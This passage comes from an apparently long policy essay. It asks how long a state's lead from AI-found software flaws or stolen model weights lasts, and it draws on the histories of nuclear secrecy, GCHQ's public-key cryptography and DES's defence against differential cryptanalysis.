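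If a state had been saving one of those flaws, others could use it within a couple of days of the repair. The state could still use the flaw against anyone who hadn't updated, so a flaw can stay useful long after it stops being secret. In April 2026, Anthropic said that more than 99 per cent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unrepaired, according to Fortune (2026). Old equipment in factories and power grids may stay open to attack for years. RAND found in a later study that flaws in infrastructure software lasted about three years on average, longer than those in other kinds of software.

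### What outlasts the lead

Flaws in popular software probably stay secret for the shortest time, because millions of people can get the program and use a public model to search it for flaws. A flaw in a rival's own missile-control software should stay secret longer, because a better public model helps only people who have the code, and most of them are the rival's own engineers.

Documents that the state has already stolen no longer depend on the flaw. They lose their value when the things they describe change, which may take years for a submarine's design and days for a ship's position. A state that finds a weakness in encryption can also read a rival's encrypted messages that it recorded earlier, and the rival can't protect those recordings by switching to a better cipher. Breaking a signature scheme has a less lasting benefit, because forged signatures stop working once everyone stops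 accepting the scheme.

Hidden access lies somewhere in between. An intruder who gets in through a flaw can create an account or leave behind a program that may keep working after the owner fixes the flaw. This access lasts until the owner finds it or replaces the machine. Public models can help owners search their networks, so hidden access may become harder to keep as those models improve. Each use also raises the risk of discovery, because data leaving a network can attract attention.

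A better turbine blade keeps working after a rival learns how to make it, unlike a flaw that becomes useless once the rival repairs it. The state loses its exclusive advantage when another country designs something equally good or takes a captured engine apart, and that country must then build a factory. A few months' lead in AI could therefore produce a longer lead in hardware, if the state can manufacture what its model designs.

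### To disclose or to withhold

A government that finds a flaw in common software has to choose between using it and getting it fixed. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh their interests. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* lists these interests as defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and relations with other countries.

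A rough rule captures the trade-off. Let v be the value of being able to use the flaw for another month, h the chance that an enemy finds it in that month, D the damage the enemy could then do at home, and q the share of that damage that disclosure would prevent. Keeping the secret for another month makes sense if

v > h × q × D

Suppose D is $200 million, disclosure would prevent half of it, and every outsider who finds the flaw is an enemy. At RAND's rate, h is about 0.5 per cent a month, and keeping the flaw secret costs the country about $490,000 a month on average. At twenty times that rate, it costs about $9.3 million a month. A flaw worth $2 million a month to an intelligence agency would be worth keeping secret in the first case but not in the second.

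People who favour secrecy have relied on a low h. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, even a good-faith review would seldom vote to disclose any of the NSA's stock of flaws. They can also argue that q is small. If maintainers are overloaded and users are slow to update, disclosure prevents less damage, and a published fix may help attackers before it protects users. Disclosure can also reveal how an agency works, and a rival may be keeping the flaws it finds secret anyway.

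The case for disclosure gets stronger as h rises. Herr and colleagues applied their higher rate, 21.9 per cent, to the 287 serious Android flaws recorded in 2016. At that rate, other people would also have found 63 of them, compared with 17 at a rate of 6 per cent. A stockpile can leak too, as the NSA's did. AI also makes v smaller, because a state with a strong model can replace a lost flaw more cheaply. Even before such models existed, exploit writers in RAND's sample typically needed 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit.

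How a government discloses a flaw also affects q. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they can deliver them, and to get them to users faster. A state that reported a flaw privately to the developer and waited for the update would give attackers less time than one that announced it immediately.

Broken ciphers are harder to deal with. Anthropic asks what researchers should do if a model breaks a cipher that people already use, and says that universities, governments and industry will have to help find the answer. Replacing a cipher in billions of devices can take years, and a warning would prompt others to look for the same weakness. But silence leaves the state's own banks and armed forces exposed to anyone who finds it independently. I think the state should at least start replacing the cipher in its own systems at once, although a sudden change across a government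 might give the secret away.

For software flaws, a state can run the best public model on the same program, on its own machines, and see whether the model finds the flaw, instead of relying on average rates from 2017. If the model finds it in a few attempts, other people soon will too, and the state loses little by reporting it. If the model fails 300 times, its chance per attempt is probably below 1 per cent, since a model with a 1 per cent chance would fail all 300 attempts only about one time in twenty. But attackers can make far more than 300 attempts between them, and the state would have to repeat the test whenever somebody published a better model.

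## What do nuclear and cryptographic secrets show about this case?

In the twentieth century, the United States and Britain kept several important discoveries secret while scientists elsewhere were working towards the same results. The best-documented cases are nuclear weapons and two advances in cryptography, the science of codes and ciphers. Each case has known dates for when the state had the secret and when outsiders caught up.

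### A measurement that Germany got wrong

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before any government asked them to. In 1939 many of them realised that splitting uranium atoms might make a bomb possible, and Leo Szilard, a Hungarian working in New York, urged colleagues outside Germany to stop publishing fission research. His first attempt failed, partly because of poor communication with the leading French group. But by June 1940 a committee of American scientists was reviewing fission papers before journals could print them.

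In *Security Classification of Information*, Quist describes one withheld paper as probably the most important. It reported how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work well in a reactor. American reactors used graphite. German scientists made similar measurements but got the wrong answer, so they chose heavy water, which they never had enough of. Germany could measure the secret number for itself, but without a published result to compare with theirs, its scientists didn't notice their mistake. Quist says only that the German programme might have gone differently if the paper had been published.

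Secrecy also slowed the Americans. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, let people know only what their own jobs required. Quist reports that this rule caused at least one significant delay and allegedly almost led to a nuclear accident at a plant in Oak Ridge.

### What the Smyth Report gave away

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an account of how it had made the bomb. In this account, the *Smyth Report* (1945), the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth wrote that citizens could decide on nuclear policy wisely only if they were informed. In a foreword, Groves warned that anyone who disclosed more than the book contained faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

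Groves had a practical reason to allow publication. The historian Wellerstein (2017) explains in *The Smyth Report* that about 500,000 people had worked on the project, and Groves feared that secrets would leak everywhere unless these people knew exactly what they could discuss. Once the book was published, they could talk about anything in it but had to keep quiet about the rest.

The editors included only information that was already known, fairly obvious or of no real use for making bombs. The book therefore contains a lot of physics but little of the chemistry and engineering that turned uranium and plutonium into weapons. Critics still thought it would help the Soviet Union too much, and President Truman made the final decision.

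The Smyth Report explained the principles behind the atomic bomb but left out what a rival would need to build one. An open-weight release like Moonshot's Kimi K3 does almost the opposite, because it provides the finished model without part of what a rival would need to make another.

### Restricted Data

Congress wrote nuclear secrecy into law in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called Restricted Data. Since a revision in 1954, the category has covered all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, except for items that officials declassify. An early draft of the 1946 act would have restricted only technology and left the related basic science free, but the drafters found the two too hard to separate.

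The "born secret" rule applies to Restricted Data. One odd result is that private inventors could create such data and then not be allowed to keep their own work, because they have no security clearance.

The government did apply the category to private work. In 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s it asked four companies to stop their research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and all four agreed. As late as 2001, the energy secretary ruled that information about a privately developed laser method for separating isotopes was Restricted Data.

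### The Progressive case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had written from interviews and public sources. The government sued, arguing that the article was dangerous because it put certain ideas together for the first time. On 28 March the judge blocked publication of the technical parts (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*; Warren, 1979).

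Warren didn't think readers could build a bomb just by following the article. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because the work takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that wouldn't work. As an example, he described a chain-reaction equation that French physicists had written in the late 1930s. They had overlooked a step that now seems elementary, and no other physicist noticed for about a year. Warren also pointed out that 26 years after the first American hydrogen bomb, only five countries had one.

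The injunction lasted less than six months. In September the *Madison Press Connection*, a local newspaper, printed a letter by Charles Hansen that explained the main principles of the bomb. The government dropped the case the next day, along with a similar one against a student newspaper in Berkeley, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from the time, says that government experts suspected leaks from their own secret court filings; if so, the lawsuit helped reveal information the government was trying to protect.

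*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court never had to decide whether the "born secret" rule violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped its case.

### Bomb designs and weights files

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. Soviet spies had obtained important information from the Manhattan Project. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including one by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord concludes that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, the key ideas in AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind.

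Spies could steal a bomb design, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own industry, including reactors and enrichment plants. The Manhattan Project had employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak to do the same work. When China tested its first bomb in October 1964, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) said this showed that "nuclear secrets do not keep", but it expected China to need many years to build a significant arsenal.

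In 1976 a Princeton student, John Aristotle Phillips, used public information to design an atomic bomb on paper, but he had no plutonium. Zhang and Henderson quote him as saying he did it to show that the government had to guard plutonium better.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) count nine countries with nuclear weapons and find no widely publicised report of anyone else having one. They suggest that the secrecy law may have indirectly helped limit the spread. The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium probably did more, since so much of the design became public. But the effects of secrecy and scarcity are hard to separate, because the government also kept methods of producing these materials secret. When it stopped the four companies' centrifuge research, it was using secrecy to keep the material scarce.

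Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science. Chips are the scarce input for using AI on a large scale, but the few needed to run one copy of a stolen model are on general sale. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain plutonium, which is much harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a ban on research into new ways of making chips outside official tracking, to keep chips scarce. The ban would resemble the policy on centrifuges.

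A thief can also use a copied weights file at once, and making the copy doesn't take long. At one gigabit per second, Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours:

(1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) / 10⁹ bits per second ≈ 12,500 seconds

A country that stole a complete bomb design in 1945 would still have needed years to build the bomb. Stealing weights is more like stealing a finished bomb that the thief can copy at almost no cost. A training recipe is closer to a bomb design, because a thief still needs data, engineers and many chips to use it. Nuclear history therefore partly supports the idea that a stolen recipe takes time to exploit, but it doesn't support the same idea about stolen weights.

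### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, so armies had to deliver keys to every unit. In 1969 the British military asked James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to look for a better way. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, including him, thought it was obviously impossible to communicate securely without sharing a secret.

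A wartime report from Bell Telephone changed Ellis's mind. It proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it, so that an eavesdropper would hear only noise and the caller would need no key. In January 1970 Ellis proved that a similar method could in theory protect written messages, but he couldn't find a practical one.

GCHQ's mathematicians looked for one for three years. Then a colleague described the problem to Clifford Cocks, who had been at the agency for about six weeks and knew little about encryption. Cocks solved it in half an hour, according to Singh (1999), in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*. In his method, the recipient chooses two prime numbers, P and Q, and reveals only their product, N. The sender turns the message, a number M, into

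C = M^N mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. With P = 3 and Q = 5, N is 15, and the message 7 becomes 13. The recipient knows the two primes and can work out from them how to reverse the calculation. Dividing 13³ by 5 leaves 2, and dividing 13 by 3 leaves 1. The only number below 15 that leaves the same remainders when divided by 5 and 3 is 7, the original message. Anyone can split 15 into 3 and 5, but if the primes are large enough, an eavesdropper who knows only N can't find them in any reasonable time.

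Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson tried to prove that this couldn't work and instead discovered a different method, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key. Neither man could tell anyone outside the agency. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the general idea and then Williamson's method, which is now named after them. In April 1977 three researchers at MIT described RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method.

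GCHQ did almost nothing with its lead. Singh explains that computers in the early 1970s were too slow for the calculations. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier (1998) thinks the agency also failed to see what the mathematics was good for. An army passes keys down its chain of command and seldom needs to talk securely to strangers, but a business needs to all the time. He adds that GCHQ didn't think of digital signatures, which the same mathematics makes possible. He also claims that the agency did not see its discovery as a way to manage keys, but this seems too strong, because both Ellis and Singh say that Ellis started from the problem of key management.

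The agency lost money and credit through secrecy. Williamson wanted to go public in 1976 to block Diffie and Hellman's patent, but his managers refused. In 1996 the company behind RSA sold for $200 million.

After 1976, GCHQ had little left to protect except the fact that it had been first. Ellis told Diffie in 1982, "you people did much more with it than we did." The agency considered going public in 1984 but dropped the plan during a scandal over a retired intelligence officer's memoirs. It published Ellis's account in December 1997, shortly after his death. By then it was responsible for protecting communications across the whole British government and wanted to be more open, according to a statement quoted in *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (Peter, 1997).

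### The hidden strength of DES

IBM's secret was far more useful. Around 1974 the company designed a cipher that became an American standard in 1977, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for some of its details, and many people suspected that those details hid a trapdoor for the NSA.

Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gave the real explanation. He had helped design DES, and his team had known about a powerful attack that outsiders had not yet discovered, now called differential cryptanalysis. In this attack, a spy gets the target to encrypt two messages, m and m′, that differ in a known way. DES mixes each message with bits of the secret key k using an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The difference between the two results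 is

(m ⊕ k) ⊕ (m′ ⊕ k) = m ⊕ m′

The key cancels out, so the spy can follow the difference into the cipher without knowing the key. DES then passes the bits through lookup tables called S-boxes, which turn some differences into others more often than chance would. By encrypting a great many pairs, the spy can spot these patterns and work out parts of the key.

IBM chose the S-boxes to make the patterns rare. A given change in a box's input produces any particular change in its output for at most 8 of the 32 possible input pairs, or a quarter of them. If a pattern has to pass through n boxes that behave independently, its chance of doing so is at most (1/4)ⁿ. The designers also made sure that a pattern would involve an average of at least 1.6 boxes per round. Over 12 rounds that is about 19 boxes, so the chance is at most about 1 in 275 billion.

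DES's defence against differential cryptanalysis worked. In July 1990, Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* showed that the attack could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. It was also faster than trying every key on versions with up to 15 rounds, but the real cipher has 16. Biham and Shamir later found a way to attack all 16, but a spy would need the target to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the spy's choosing, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

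IBM kept quiet after talks with the NSA because publishing its reasons would have revealed the attack and weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography. How much the NSA used the attack against foreign ciphers is not public. Some foreign ciphers were certainly vulnerable, since FEAL, from the Japanese telephone company NTT, was one of the first ciphers broken when outsiders developed the method.

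A state that quietly used a secret AI model to strengthen common software could face the same suspicion IBM did, because outsiders can't tell a hidden repair from a trapdoor.

DES also resembles an open-weight model because anyone could use and study it while its makers kept part of their method secret. Researchers worked out several of the rules behind the S-boxes from the published tables, but the attack that explained those rules was not openly published for 16 years.

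### How long the leads lasted

| Secret | State had it | Outsiders had it | Lead | What ended the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 (Soviet Union) | 4 years | Spying and a Soviet industrial effort |
| Principles of the hydrogen bomb | By November 1952 | September 1979 (the public) | Nearly 27 years | Hansen's letter |
| General idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | Independent discovery |
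| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months | Independent discovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | July 1990 | 16 years | Independent discovery |

The hydrogen bomb has the longest lead only because the table compares the government with the public. Four other countries had built one by then, so rivals' capability R had risen a long way. The public floor F had hardly moved, because a bomb can't be downloaded the way open model weights can.

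Five leads are a small, biased sample. We know about them only because somebody eventually revealed them. A secret that nobody outside has matched would be missing from the table, so the table may leave out the longest-lasting secrets.

All five leads are still far longer than the roughly three months by which the best open-weight model trailed the best released closed one in December 2026. One reason is that more people are now looking for the same things. Suppose a single outside team would have needed 16 years on average to discover differential cryptanalysis. If 12 equally good teams had searched independently, each with a constant chance of success, the first would have found it after an average of 16/12 years, or 16 months. This calculation only illustrates how more searchers could shorten the life of a secret, because one case can't establish the true rate of discovery, and AI developers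 read one another's papers, so they don't work independently.

How long a discovery stays secret depends on how many people are looking for it as well as how difficult it is. Cocks needed only half an hour once he had heard the question, and the general idea stayed secret for over six years largely because hardly anyone outside GCHQ was working on it. Dozens of companies are now trying to work out how to train a better model. A state should therefore expect its general training methods to leak or be rediscovered sooner than the answer to a narrow question that only its own engineers are asking.

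Private ownership makes secrecy harder, though not impossible. IBM kept the NSA's secret for years, and the centrifuge companies stopped their research when asked. But IBM sold computers, so it lost little by keeping an attack on ciphers to itself. An AI company makes money by selling access to its best models, so a government that wanted them kept secret would have to pay the company or force it.

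In the United States, a ban on publishing AI research could be challenged in court. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat it as censorship before publication, as they did the ban on Morland's article. Such a ban is lawful only if the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. Mark and Scher think model weights probably have less legal protection than research papers. In a 1990s case about encryption software, an appeals court distinguished code that people read from code written only for machines, although its ruling doesn't bind other courts. The government may therefore find it easier to stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model than to stop a professor from explaining how to build one.

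Few countries could have built an atomic bomb in the 1940s, and each would have needed a government project to do it. AI Frontiers points out that a government AI project today would compete for engineers with private companies in both the United States and China. Even in 1979, an American court order failed to keep the hydrogen bomb's principles out of a local newspaper, and American courts have no power over developers in Beijing.
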